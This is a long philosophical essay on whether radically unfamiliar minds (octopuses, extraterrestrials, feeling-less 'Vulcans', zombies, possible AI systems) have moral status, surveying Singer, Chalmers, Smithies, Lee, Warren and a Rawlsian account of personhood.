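# Does being radically unlike us weaken or strengthen a mind's claim to moral consideration?

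## What moral status is and the ways a mind can be unlike ours

A being has moral status if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. Most people grant moral status to other humans and to at least some animals. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status, and the disagreement is harder to settle for beings less like humans, such as octopuses, insects, intelligent creatures from another planet, or beings that think but have no emotions.

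Compare two injured animals. A dog with a crushed paw whimpers, holds the paw off the ground and flattens its ears, and hardly anyone watching doubts that the dog is in pain or that its pain is a reason to help. An octopus gives a human observer much less to go on. *The Persistence of Memory* (2025) describes a wild octopus that used its damaged arms less than its sound ones in risky movements, possibly because it remembered the injury. In a laboratory experiment that *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026) recounts, octopuses that had received an injection of acid in one arm groomed the spot and learned to avoid the chamber they associated with it. On the other side, *Designing Brains for Pain* points out that even an amputated octopus arm will reject a sardine soaked in bitter quinine, and treats such responses as local reflexes that provide no evidence of felt pain.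 (That explanation fits a flinching arm better than it fits learning to avoid a place.)

If the octopus does feel something, its unlikeness to us might weaken its claim to moral consideration compared with the dog's, strengthen it, or make no difference.

### The basic terms

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers sets out the standard view that humans and dogs have moral status and cups do not. A being has full moral status if it matters as much as ordinary humans do and in the same way, and partial moral status if it matters for its own sake to any extent. A neighbour's dog has some moral status if kicking it wrongs the dog, but none if the kick is wrong only because it upsets the neighbour.

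According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, full moral status usually includes a very strong presumption against killing, hurting or experimenting on a being, even to benefit others. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help it and to treat it fairly. When utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, say a being has moral status, they mean only that its welfare must be included in that total. Any being with moral status is a moral patient in the wide sense. Robert Jones, in *Animal Cognition and Moral Status*, uses the term more narrowly, for beings such as infants and wolves that cannot deliberate about right and wrong. Nobody can blame them for what they do, but others still have duties towards them.

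Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. Thomas Nagel gave the usual explanation of it in *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), which is that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. Most bats perceive the world by sonar, using the echoes of their high-pitched shrieks to discriminate distance, size, shape, motion and texture about as finely as we do by sight. Nagel argued that imagining having webbed arms, catching insects in the mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day tells us only what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat. In his view, we cannot imagine what it is like for the bat because our imagination draws only on human experience.

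Nagel asked his readers to think of intelligent Martians who try to form an idea of human experience and fail because their minds have a different structure. The Martians would be wrong to infer that there is nothing in particular it is like to be human, as we know from our own experience. So our inability to imagine a creature's experience is not a reason to deny that it has any, and it is not evidence that the creature has experience either. Nagel took it for granted that bats have experience because they are mammals, and he chose them over wasps and flounders because people are less confident that more distantly related animals have experience.

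Some experiences feel good or bad, and this quality is called valence. A toothache has negative valence, a warm bath on a cold day has positive valence, and the sight of a grey wall may have none. Sentience is the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. It is narrower than consciousness. A creature that could experience only neutral flashes of brightness would be conscious but not sentient. Chalmers notes that writers use "sentience" for this capacity, for consciousness in general, and sometimes for mere responsiveness to stimuli, with or without experience.

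Agency is the capacity to pursue goals. A dog that digs under a fence to get out has a simple form of it, and a person who questions whether a career is worth having, and gives it up, has a richer form. An interest is a stake in how things go. In *All Animals Are Equal*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1986) holds that only beings that can suffer or enjoy things have interests. In his examples, a mouse has an interest in not being tormented, but a stone has no interest in not being kicked along a road. Others attribute interests more widely, and Chalmers mentions a common view in environmental ethics that trees matter to some degree in their own right, though they are not conscious. A welfare subject is a being whose life can go better or worse for it. A dog is a welfare subject because life in a cramped cage is worse for the dog, but a car is not, even though rust damages it.

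### Bentham's question and equal consideration

In 1789 Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, argued that the number of an animal's legs, the hair on its skin and whether it has a tail are no better reasons for leaving it to a tormentor than skin colour is for leaving a human to one. He also rejected reason and speech as the dividing line, arguing that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a newborn baby. He wrote that the question to ask about animals is "Can they suffer?"

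Singer turned this into a general argument. Humans differ in intelligence, moral capacity, ability to communicate and even capacity for pleasure and pain, so a demand for equality that rested on sameness would fail. Equality therefore has to be a rule for treating people, one that gives each person's interests the same weight as anyone else's similar interests. If superior intelligence does not entitle one human to use another for his own ends, Singer sees no way for it to entitle humans to use animals. He argues that our concern for others ought not to depend on "what they are like". He calls it speciesism to favour an interest because its owner is human, a term he took from Richard Ryder and modelled on racism.

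If one accepts this principle, a being's claim to moral consideration depends on whether it has an interest and how strong that interest is. Octopuses and dogs may well differ in ways that affect the answers, but strangeness in itself neither weakens nor strengthens the claim. Equal consideration can still lead to very different treatment. For example, Singer thinks it is meaningless to discuss a pig's right to vote, because a pig cannot vote.

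Under the principle, like suffering counts equally "in so far as rough comparisons can be made", but the comparisons get rougher as minds become less like ours. The principle alone also does not establish that suffering and enjoyment are the right starting point. Chalmers thinks that a conscious being could have moral status without being able to feel either. Jones reports that the American philosopher Tom Regan based animal rights on a broader set of mental features, including beliefs, desires, memory and a sense of the future. These philosophers disagree about which beings qualify, but on all of their views, being unlike us excludes a creature only if it means the creature lacks whatever moral status depends on.

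On the view that Jones calls anthropocentric, full moral status comes from being human, so a being can lack it simply because it belongs to another species. Jones objects that defenders of this view need to explain why a biological category should matter morally, and that Spock's father in *Star Trek*, a Vulcan, surely counts. Defenders can appeal instead to capacities that typical humans have, such as language and self-awareness, but then they have to explain the moral status of humans who lack those capacities.

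### Five kinds of unlikeness

People often mean different things when they call a mind "alien". Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found in *Xeno-Interpretability* that writing about language models uses the word for a system's abilities, its goals, or its capacity for ideas that humans were unlikely to reach. For questions of moral status, it seems useful to distinguish five ways a mind can be unlike ours.

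A mind can differ from ours in its material, or substrate. Humans, dogs and octopuses all think with nerve cells. An extraterrestrial might have some other chemistry, and an artificial mind would have electronic circuits.

Minds can also differ greatly in how their nervous systems are organised, even when the material is the same. The pigeon forebrain has a different layout from the mammalian neocortex, though researchers have found repeated, column-like circuits in it. The octopus is more distantly related to us than the pigeon is. Singer notes in an essay for Nautilus that our last common ancestor with the octopus was a worm-like creature that lived 600 million years ago.

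Motives and emotions may also differ. A creature might want things that no human wants, or want things without feeling anything about them. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan suggests that aspects of consciousness that occur together in humans could occur separately in other beings. His example is an artificial system that is aware of its surroundings but has no emotions and cannot suffer.

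Minds may also differ from ours in their unity. We ordinarily assume that an animal has only one point of view. In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) ask whether every bird might be a pair of cooperating subjects, because birds have nothing like the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the human cortex. They raise a similar question about the octopus and say that current evidence is not enough to answer either question.

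The last is expression, which depends on the observer as well as on the creature. Even reading dogs takes some learning. In *Human Perception of Fear in Dogs Varies According to Experience with Dogs*, Wan, Bolger and Champagne (2012) showed 2,163 people videos of dogs that a panel of professionals had sorted into happy and fearful. Nearly everyone recognised the happy dogs. With the fearful ones, people who had never lived with a dog chose "fearful" with a probability of .30, against more than .70 for people who worked with dogs. Inexperienced people can still pick up on a dog's feelings. *Humans Process Dog and Human Facial Affect in Similar Ways* found that untrained participants gave lower ratings to photographs of dogs' faces taken during an unpleasant provocation than to those taken before it.

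Rats call at pitches above the range of human hearing. In *Humans correctly assign emotional valence of rat vocalizations*, Maier, Ishiyama and colleagues (2026) shifted the calls down into that range, and listeners could tell positive calls from negative ones, although the size of the shift made some difference. So pitch was a large part of what had hidden the rats' emotions from us. We can't assume the same of every species, since *Dogs' reactions to motivations and emotions in conspecific and heterospecific vocalizations* (2026) cites studies in which people failed to read the calls of unfamiliar or distantly related species.

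A being can be strange in one of these respects and ordinary in another. The octopus has familiar cells in an unfamiliar arrangement, and it solves problems that we easily recognise as problems. A being without emotions could have a human body and speak fluent English. E.T., in Steven Spielberg's film, comes from another planet but feels homesick. Singer asks students whether scientists would have been entitled to kill and dissect E.T. for the sake of extremely interesting research, and they unanimously say no. Their answer is decent evidence that they do not really believe the species boundary settles the matter, but poor evidence about radically different minds, since E.T. is alien mainly in where he comes from and has the sort of feelings that win over a human audience.

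So there is also no single distance between a given mind and ours. Birch and colleagues make a parallel point about experience, which they say can vary among animals on five dimensions: richness of perception, richness of evaluation (how finely an animal feels things as good or bad), unity at a time, continuity over time, and awareness of self. They argue that no one scale can combine these, so it barely makes sense to ask whether a human is "more conscious" than an octopus. Elephants, for example, probably have much richer experiences of smell than humans do, and less detailed vision. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) applies the scheme to crows and their relatives and concludes that, if they are conscious, their experience stands out for its richness over time, even compared with humans.

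### Four things that difference might alter

Someone who thinks that the octopus's strangeness counts against it could mean several things. The octopus may have no claim, because it lacks whatever moral status depends on. It may have a claim that is hard for us to detect. We may owe it different treatment than we owe a dog, because different things are good and bad for it. Or its claim may carry less weight, perhaps because an octopus can suffer less than a dog can. A difference between two minds could change any one of these without changing the others.

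Jones separates moral considerability, which is being "in the club" of things whose interests we must consider, from moral significance, which is how much a member counts. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* observes that most of the properties philosophers propose as the basis of moral status come in degrees, so a theory has to specify how much of the property is enough to qualify. Shanahan (2024) writes that the less human-like a candidate is, the more problematic it becomes to ascribe consciousness to it. This concerns what we can know as observers, and the candidate may still be conscious.

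Confusing these can lead people to argue when they don't disagree. One person might say that an extraterrestrial's pain matters exactly as much as a similar pain in a dog, and another that we should give the extraterrestrial somewhat less weight in our decisions. In the Nautilus essay, Singer holds both positions without contradiction. In his view, pain of the same intensity and duration is equally bad whatever the species or planet of the one who feels it. But the suffering of a distant form of life is harder to detect, so he recommends equal consideration "with a discount for uncertainty". The discount would shrink if we learned more.

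A rescuer who can save either a human or a rabbit from death may choose the human without ranking humans higher in moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if death deprives the human of far more than it deprives the rabbit, there is a stronger reason to save the human even if the two have the same status.

The confusion can also make a claim look stronger than it is. People might reasonably urge special care around a creature whose distress we cannot read, since we could hurt it badly and never notice. But this reason for caution comes from our own limits, and it does not give the creature a higher moral status than the dog with the crushed paw.

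## Minds that experience but do not feel pleasure or pain

A dog with a crushed paw is conscious, feels pain and wants the pain to stop. Because all three are present in the dog, we cannot tell from its case which of them its moral status depends on. Philosophers have tried to find out by imagining beings that have some of the three without the others.

Singer's test would exclude a conscious, intelligent being without feelings, which Chalmers thinks is a serious mistake. He is sympathetic to the idea that moral status requires consciousness, though he does not find it obvious. But he considers it "near-obviously false" that moral status also requires good or bad feelings.

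### Zombies and Vulcans

A philosophical zombie is an imagined being that is as much like a human as possible but has no experience at all. It talks, holds down a job and yells when someone steps on its foot. In Chalmers's first case, a runaway trolley is about to go down one of two tracks, with one conscious human on the first and five zombies on the second. Leaving aside any good the zombies might do for others, many people would save the human. That suggests zombies lack full moral status. They might still have a little, since one being that matters a great deal could outweigh five that each matter slightly.

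Chalmers tests whether zombies matter at all by asking whether it would be worse to kill a whole planet of them or one conscious chicken. People disagree about this case, and his own intuitions are unclear. In practice he would kill the chicken, partly because he might be wrong about zombies. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens, the expected loss from killing a thousand zombies equals the loss from killing one chicken, and a planet would hold far more than a thousand. So someone could spare the planet while thinking that zombies very probably have no moral status. He is most confident about the choice between one human and one zombie, where he thinks we should clearly save the human.

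A philosophical Vulcan is conscious and can perceive, think and act, but nothing it experiences feels good or bad. The Vulcans of *Star Trek* do not qualify, because they have emotions and have learned to control them. Chalmers knows of no actual human who qualifies either. He mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who cannot feel physical pain and feels little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of pleasant experiences. A Vulcan would not eat good food for enjoyment, but it could still try to advance science or help its neighbours because it judges these things important.

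Chalmers thinks we should not kill five Vulcans, imagined beings who are conscious but feel no pleasure or pain, to save one ordinary human. He calls it monstrous for a driver to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the road. He would not want to become a Vulcan, and he allows that a human's prospects of joy or suffering could decide a choice between one human and one Vulcan. But he thinks a Vulcan's life matters about as much as a human's and in much the same way.

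Andreas Mogensen, a moral philosopher at Oxford, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he shares the intuition that Vulcans have some moral standing. He said it would surely be wrong to kill millions of them to give a hamster a treat. But someone could agree and still think that each Vulcan matters only slightly, so this example, like the driver's case, supports a weaker conclusion than Chalmers wants. Only the comparison with humans bears on full moral status, and the evidence there is mostly Chalmers's own strong reaction.

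Chalmers has an argument for people who do not share his view. It starts with hypothetical humans whose pleasures and pains are real but tiny. If they matter about as much as everyone else, it is hard to see how losing the last trace of feeling could reduce them from full moral status to none. If they matter only a fraction as much, actual people with a narrow emotional range would seem to matter less than people with a wide one, which Chalmers regards as obviously false.

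The second half of this argument is persuasive. The first half is weaker, because any theory that sets a minimum for moral status implies that a small difference can decide whether a creature has it. On Chalmers's own preferred theory, that difference is between a creature with minimal experience and one with none. A defender of the sentience requirement can reply that any creature with feelings has something at stake, and that above this minimum the strength of the feelings makes no difference to status. The argument does seem to rule out a theory on which moral status rises and falls with emotional range.

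### Whether anything is at stake for a Vulcan

Some people doubt that Vulcans are possible. Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, points out that even abstract thinking in humans comes with a sense of effort, curiosity or ease. But he thinks it would be hard to show that thinking must come with such feelings, and Chalmers notes that many everyday perceptions seem neutral.

Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, grants that Vulcans, conscious beings who feel no pleasure or pain, are possible, but denies that they have moral status. He warns that they are easy to imagine wrongly, because pleasure includes being pleased about something as well as having pleasant sensations. An injured motorcyclist who is numb from an anaesthetic can still be pleased to have survived. A Vulcan scientist would not be pleased about a discovery, disappointed by a failed experiment, or even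 quietly satisfied with her work.

He also thinks that the trolley cases don't separate whether destroying something is wrong from whether it has moral status. It would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest to shorten a commute, but the rainforest has no moral status, because it matters only through its effects on beings that do. We might be reluctant to kill Vulcans for a similar reason. Chalmers replies that killing a Vulcan seems just about as bad even if we stipulate that its death affects nobody else. This answers the rainforest comparison well, but it doesn't address Smithies's other suggestion, that Vulcans arouse our sympathy because we imagine them looking and behaving like humans.

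Smithies's main argument starts with zombies, which he and Chalmers both think lack moral status. He wants to explain why they lack it. A zombie has no experiences, so it cannot feel pleasure. But if friendship and achievement also make a life go better, it is not clear why a zombie could not have those. Both philosophers reject the explanation that only experiences can make a life go better or worse, because of Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment. Two people can have exactly the same experiences, one among real friends and the other inside a machine that simulates them, and the one with real friends seems to have the better life.

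Smithies offers a different explanation, in two steps. The first step is the resonance constraint, the philosopher Peter Railton's idea that whatever is good for a person must have some connection with what that person would find attractive, at least if rational and aware. Railton thought that denying this would give us "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Smithies adapts the constraint into a condition for being a welfare subject. To meet it, a being must want some things for their own sake, or have similar attitudes, and these wants or attitudes must give it reasons to act.

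In the second step, Smithies holds that wanting something for its own sake gives us a reason to pursue it only because we are disposed to feel pleasure at the thought of it. For example, a man's long walk in the hot sun to buy a beer makes sense because the thought of drinking the beer pleases him. Smithies does not think this makes all action selfish, since parents can feel pleasure at the thought of their children doing well and still act entirely for the children's sake. Zombies feel nothing and Vulcans feel no pleasure or displeasure, so on this view nothing can be good or bad for either.

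To support the second step, Smithies uses an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. He has no interest in music or news, and he gets no pleasure from turning radios on. Quinn thought that the state might explain Radioman's behaviour without making it sensible. Smithies concludes that Radioman does not really want the radios on, because he has no disposition to feel pleasure in the thought of turning them on. Smithies thinks a Vulcan relates to science as Radioman does to radios.

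Chalmers is inclined to say that Radioman does want to turn on radios and has at least some reason to do it. More importantly, he thinks Vulcans are not much like Radioman. A Vulcan scientist runs an experiment because she believes that it will advance science and that science is important. Smithies answers that a belief about what is important cannot justify an action unless something justifies the belief, and in that case the belief only passes the justification along. He thinks pleasure can stop this regress because we can be pleased about something for no further reason. Chalmers responds that the same reasoning would cause trouble for beliefs about mathematics. If mathematical beliefs can be justified by intuitions, or by how well they fit together, a Vulcan's beliefs about value can be too.

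This reply to Radioman seems to work. He has no opinion about whether turning on radios is worthwhile, so the example cannot show that he is missing pleasure rather than a belief that he is doing something good. Quinn thought Radioman was missing the belief. Smithies objects that children and animals can act reasonably without any beliefs about value. That is true, but it shows just that such beliefs are not the only source of reasons.

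However, a Vulcan could have an excellent reason to advance science without having a personal stake in it. If curing a disease is important, it is important whoever finds the cure, and success or failure might make no difference to how well the Vulcan's own life goes. To show that Vulcans are welfare subjects, Chalmers needs more than the point that their actions can be reasonable.

He also cites neuroscientists who argue that the brain has separate systems for "wanting" and "liking", each of which can operate without the other. This is evidence against the view that motivation requires pleasure, but it does not answer Smithies, who already accepts that Vulcans could be motivated.

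There may be another way for a Vulcan's life to go well or badly. On some theories of wellbeing, certain things benefit us whether or not we care about them. Mogensen gives the example of knowing deep truths about the universe, which he notes a Vulcan could do. Smithies doubts that knowledge benefits anyone who has no curiosity for it to satisfy. A further problem for Chalmers is that zombies might be able to know these truths too, so this way of including Vulcans could also include beings with no experience.

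### The blob on the sea floor

If consciousness is enough for moral status, some extremely simple creatures have moral status. Smithies imagines the Blob, a creature that drifts on the ocean floor and cannot move itself. It has a thin stream of sensations, perceptions and thoughts. When it sees something red, it may think "That is red", but it does not care whether red things are present, or even whether it stays alive. We could not benefit it by bringing red objects closer. We could destroy it, but Smithies thinks this would not harm it, because nothing is good or bad for a creature that cares about nothing.

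Chalmers describes a simpler blob, which has occasional experiences of brightness and no thoughts. It resembles an example from an earlier paper by Andrew Lee, who compared two worlds, one containing only a creature that experiences slight brightness and the other only a creature with no experience. Lee judged that neither world had any value of the relevant kind, and Shepherd agrees. Mogensen imagines Lee's creature on the sea floor beside an otherwise identical one with no experience, and he is inclined to think that the conscious creature has no more claim on us than the other.

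Chalmers is less sure about the blob than about Vulcans. He leans towards giving it some moral status because he thinks any experience may involve some meaningful contact with the world. He is inclined to reject the resonance constraint, since he thinks consciousness could be good for a being that has no attitude towards it. He adds that if the blob were rational enough, it would find its experience attractive.

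The last point is not very convincing. Under Railton's constraint, we can ask what someone would want if they were rational and aware, but this question naturally applies to people who already care about some things and are confused or badly informed about others. A blob rational enough to form preferences would be a very different creature, and it is not clear why we should use its preferences to judge what is good for the original blob.

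Smithies also gives reasons to doubt that bare consciousness is good for anyone. Faced with a permanent coma, he would not prefer a future in which he experienced only a monotonous tune in his head. His second example is a creature that feels only mild pain. If being conscious were a substantial benefit in itself, it would outweigh sufficiently mild pain and the creature would have a good life overall, which seems implausible. Neither example proves that consciousness has no value. Smithies accepts that a universe with experience in it might be more remarkable than one without, but this would not make the experience good for the creature that has it.

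If the brightness-only blob has no moral status, Chalmers would restrict status to beings that consciously feel, think or act, which would exclude the blob but include the Vulcan. The overall view he finds "somewhat attractive" is more generous. It holds that consciousness of any kind is necessary and sufficient for partial moral status, and that conscious thought is necessary and sufficient for full moral status.

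Taken literally, the two-tier view has some odd results. Smithies's Blob has conscious thoughts, however dull, so it would matter as much as an adult human. A newborn baby that felt pain but had no conscious thoughts would have only partial status. Chalmers presents the view as a starting point and says that full status might need further conditions, especially if many animals turn out to have conscious thoughts. It probably does need them, because his Vulcan example seems persuasive largely because the Vulcan's mental life is rich, and the mere presence of thought does not capture that richness.

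### A life at exactly zero

Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, argues that every conscious being is a welfare subject. This is compatible with his earlier judgement about the brightness-only creature, though it may look like a reversal. Lee still doubts that consciousness in itself makes anyone better off. He now argues that it gives a being a level of welfare, even if that level can only be zero.

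Lee's test case is a creature called Zero, which can experience only a neutral grey and has no desires or knowledge. He compares Zero to a photon, which always has an electric charge of zero. The number three, by contrast, has no charge at all, because charge does not apply to numbers. In the same way, Zero has a welfare level of zero, while a houseplant has no welfare level. He thinks it is reasonable to say that Zero's life is worse than a life in paradise and better than a life in hell. We cannot exclude Zero just because its welfare never changes, since a creature that could experience only one unvarying pleasure would clearly be a welfare subject, even though it too could not do better or worse.

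The photon example shows that having a value of zero differs from having no value, but it doesn't settle which is true of Zero. Lee admits that the case is not obvious and suggests letting the theory that does best on clearer cases decide it. If he is right, little follows for how we should treat Zero, since nothing we do could make its life better or worse, and so it has no interests for us to protect. It would affect some calculations, however. If a world contained one person with a welfare level of 10, adding Zero would lower the average to 5.

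A person who is only temporarily in a neutral state is a harder case. *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View* (van der Deijl 2025), which uses "sentience" for consciousness of any kind, describes Constanze, an imaginary patient whose illness has left her conscious but stuck with experiences whose total value to her is zero. A treatment would let her enjoy things again, and we would clearly wrong her if we could easily provide it and did not. So her moral status cannot depend on whether her present consciousness is good for her.

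Smithies bases moral status on the capacity for pleasure or displeasure, which Constanze might still have because doctors can cure her. Van der Deijl replies that this makes "capacity" very broad. It would also include a frozen embryo, which could develop into a being that feels pleasure, and consciousness would then no longer be necessary for moral status. If "capacity" means only what a being can do immediately, Constanze loses her status. We could instead ask whether the parts of her brain that produce good and bad experiences are still intact. This test would fit our judgement about Constanze fairly well, but it would be harder to apply to a mind with a very different structure, because we might not know which parts to look for.

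Constanze's case is strong evidence against tying moral status to what someone can currently feel. It is weaker evidence that Vulcans have moral status, because much of our reason to help her seems to come from the life she could have after treatment. Van der Deijl thinks we would owe her the treatment even if she had been in this state since birth. That seems right, but a cure is still possible in that version of the case.

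### Conscious motives

Luke Roelofs proposes a requirement that would include Vulcans and exclude blobs, which is that a being must have conscious states that motivate it. As Shepherd sets out the argument, a being has moral status if and only if it has morally significant interests. Its interests must be capable of motivating it, which is a version of the resonance constraint. The kind of motivation involved in having interests requires consciousness. So moral status requires conscious motivation. Pain can supply this, and so can a Vulcan's conscious judgement that science is worth pursuing. (Roelofs is unsure whether Vulcans are possible.)

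Chalmers considers this requirement much more tenable than one of pleasure or pain, but he suspects that it still leaves some beings out. He imagines a pure thinker that has rich conscious thoughts about mathematics and philosophy but no senses, feelings or motives to act. He judges that killing it would be a very serious wrong, comparable to killing an ordinary human. But a being that works through a proof seems to want to finish it, which would give it conscious motives. Chalmers can specify that the thoughts arise without any wish to think them, though he is not certain that this is possible. The pure thinker then starts to resemble Smithies's Blob, though its thoughts are more interesting, and it is harder to be confident that killing it would be like killing a person.

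Shepherd questions whether the motivation has to be conscious. Roelofs thinks that empathy with a zombie is a mistake, because a zombie claims to feel things that it does not feel. Shepherd therefore imagines a zombie Vulcan, which makes no false claims about feelings and asks us only to respect its goals, values and plans. If we owe this respect to a conscious Vulcan, he cannot find a good reason to deny it to the zombie.

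Shepherd is torn about Vulcans. He finds some force in the philosopher David DeGrazia's judgement about a similar case, that nothing is at stake for conscious angels who do what is right without feeling anything about it. But Shepherd is also drawn to Chalmers's judgement, and he looks for something that would explain it. The richness of a Vulcan's experience does not seem enough. If a single experience of brightness is worth nothing, it is not clear why adding neutral sounds, textures and thoughts should eventually produce something of value.

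The best explanation Shepherd can find is that consciousness puts a being in direct contact with valuable things. Chalmers similarly speculates that things can be meaningful only to a conscious being. But Shepherd argues that knowledge is also a kind of contact with value. If zombies can know anything, they can know that a painting is beautiful or that self-sacrifice is noble, and plan their lives accordingly. He is "very tempted" to conclude that such a zombie would deserve moral consideration.

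Smithies and Shepherd, who disagree about almost everything else here, both find it hard to include Vulcans without including zombies. This is the most serious problem for Chalmers. He can coherently say that goals matter in a conscious being but not in a zombie, and this fits his reactions to the trolley cases. But Smithies can explain why zombies lack moral status, while Chalmers has only the beginnings of an explanation. Anyone who is certain that it would be wrong to kill a Vulcan, however, will think that Smithies's explanation goes too far, because it also excludes Vulcans.

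### Which differences would cost a being its status

The choice between these theories may matter little for animals. Chalmers thinks feelings are among the most primitive forms of consciousness in evolution, so most or all conscious animals probably have them. An octopus, for example, is unlikely to be conscious without feeling pleasure or pain. People disagree about whether insects are conscious, but he finds it very plausible that if they are, they feel pain. Sponges presumably do not feel pain, but they have no nervous system, and there is little reason to think they are conscious.

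Artificial systems could be different, because engineers have clearer ideas about how to build in perception and thought than feelings. Chalmers sees a serious possibility that conscious systems will exist before any that feel pleasure or pain. If moral status requires such feelings, people could use these systems as tools and would have a reason to keep feelings out of them. But if Chalmers is right about Vulcans, some of these systems might have full moral status.

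The table compares the imagined beings under five views. Smithies requires pleasure or displeasure for moral consideration, Roelofs requires conscious motives, and Lee holds that any consciousness is enough. Chalmers tentatively proposes two tiers, and Shepherd is tempted by the view that knowing what is valuable and planning accordingly is enough.

| Being | Pleasure or displeasure | Conscious motives | Any consciousness | Two tiers | Knowledge of value and plans |
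|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full | Yes |
| Vulcan | No | Yes | Yes | Full | Yes |
| Pure thinker | No | Only if it wants to think | Yes | Full | Unclear |
| Blob with simple thoughts | No | No | Yes | Full, unless we add conditions | No |
| Blob with only brightness | No | No | Yes | Partial | No |
| Zombie | No | No | Not a welfare subject | None, tentatively | Yes |

The first column sets the strictest requirement, but even there a being loses its status only if it has no capacity for good or bad feelings. The feelings can be very different from ours. An extraterrestrial that loved bitter cold, found music painful and never felt anything like grief or affection would meet Smithies's requirement as easily as a dog does. Neither its chemistry nor a face we could not read would count against it.

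If Roelofs is right, a being without feelings can also merit moral consideration, as long as it is consciously moved to do something. Lee's view is even more permissive, since a creature could lack feelings, thoughts and goals and still be a welfare subject if it experienced something. Shepherd is tempted by a different view, which excludes the blobs from moral consideration because they have no plans but includes a zombie, even though it has no experience.

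## Agency and interests without experience

Other philosophers share Shepherd's view that a being with no experience might deserve moral consideration. Some think persons matter because they can reason and choose. Others think anything with desires can be harmed, whether or not it feels the harm.

A rescue case makes these views easier to compare. A landslide on a distant planet has trapped two creatures, and a rescuer has time to free only one. One is a planner that has spent thirty years mapping the planet's rivers. It keeps its promises, argues with its colleagues about fairness, and has twice changed its mind about what is worth doing, but it has never experienced anything. The other is a crab in severe pain from a crushed claw, and it has no plans. The rescuer knows all this. On Singer's view, the rescuer has a reason to help the crab for its own sake but no such reason to help the planner.

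### Warren's space traveller

In *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion* (1973), the philosopher Mary Anne Warren imagined a space traveller who lands on an unknown planet and meets beings utterly unlike any he has heard of. To treat them morally, he must decide whether they are people with full moral rights or something he may eat. Warren used the case to separate being a person from being genetically human, because she thought the traditional argument against abortion confused the two.

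The traveller might look for religion, art, or the making of tools and shelters. Warren thinks these would be good evidence that the creatures were people, but that it would be too anthropocentric to treat their absence as evidence against it. We can imagine people who have outgrown such things or never developed them. She proposes five traits as central to being a person:

1. consciousness of objects and events, inside or outside the being, and in particular the capacity to feel pain
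2. reasoning, which is the developed capacity to solve new and relatively complex problems
3. self-motivated activity, which is relatively independent of genetic or direct external control
4. the capacity to communicate, by whatever means, on indefinitely many topics
5. self-concepts and self-awareness, as an individual, as a member of a race, or both.

Warren thinks a being can be a person without having all five traits. In her view, consciousness and reasoning may well be enough, and those two plus self-motivated activity quite probably are, but a being with none of the five is certainly not a person. She also wrote that citizens of the next century should be ready to recognise self-aware robots and intelligent inhabitants of other worlds as people "in the fullest sense".

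The planner has every trait except consciousness, at least if a being can be self-aware without experience. Warren's criteria do not settle its case, because every combination she calls sufficient includes consciousness, but she does not say consciousness is necessary. The crab can feel pain, so it has a little in common with a person. Warren thinks a being's right to life is stronger the more the being resembles a person in these respects, and she gives a newborn guppy, which also seems able to feel pain, only a very weak one. The crab would presumably rank near the guppy. But a creature with a weak right to life could still have a strong claim to relief from pain.

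None of the five traits depends on what a being is made of or where it comes from, but all are modelled on the normal adult human, so a creature would get no credit for a remarkable capacity that humans lack. Warren also assumes that the traveller can tell which traits the beings have. McKeown, in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, warns that we may think a being has no preferences when we have only failed to recognise them, especially when its body lets it do things ours does not. In the film *Her*, an operating system called Samantha loves hundreds of people at once, and the man who loves her cannot understand how this does not lessen her love for him.

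Warren's criteria awkwardly imply that newborn babies are not yet persons. In a 1982 postscript, she argued that killing them is still virtually never justified in a society like hers, partly because they are so close to being persons and partly because other people want to adopt them. Her argument therefore protects babies partly for the sake of other people.

### Persons without feelings

Immanuel Kant based the dignity of persons on rational autonomy, the capacity to govern one's conduct by principles one recognises as binding. He called autonomy the ground of the dignity "of a human and of every rational nature" (quoted in Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, *Artificial Persons*, 2026). He thought morality binds beings because they are rational, so a rational extraterrestrial would have the same basic duties and dignity as a rational human, however strange its body or tastes.

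Howells-Whitaker and Lazar work with a later and more modest version of this idea, from the American political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls wanted a description of citizens that people with conflicting religions and philosophies could all accept. In *Political Liberalism* he defines a person by two moral powers. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which means understanding, applying, and wanting to act on fair terms of cooperation. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, which means forming, revising, and pursuing a view of what makes one's own life worthwhile. Rawls counts anyone with both powers as a full and equal member of society in questions of justice. His definition does not mention sentience, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that it does not tacitly require sentience either.

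A being can understand principles of justice and apply them to a proposed law even if it feels nothing. Rawls also wants people to act from the principles and not merely in line with them, which sounds more like a demand for a certain state of mind. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think his real concern was with people who obey the rules only while it suits them. He needed a commitment that would survive a change of circumstances, such as moving from the majority to the minority. A being without feelings could have that commitment, and we might be able to test it more thoroughly than a human's. Kant doubted that anyone could be certain from experience that a person had acted purely from duty.

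Howells-Whitaker and Lazar illustrate a conception of the good with an artist who is devoted to her work and does not care about her own happiness. Rawls would have to accept this as a view of the good life, and a being that could not be happy might hold the same view. Affection is harder to explain, because Rawls expects citizens to have attachments to one another. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that attachments matter in his theory because they lead us to act for other people's sake, and that a steady disposition to give weight to how others fare could also lead us to do this.

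On this account the planner is a person and the crab is not. (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are writing about AI systems, and they do not think any existing system has the two moral powers.)

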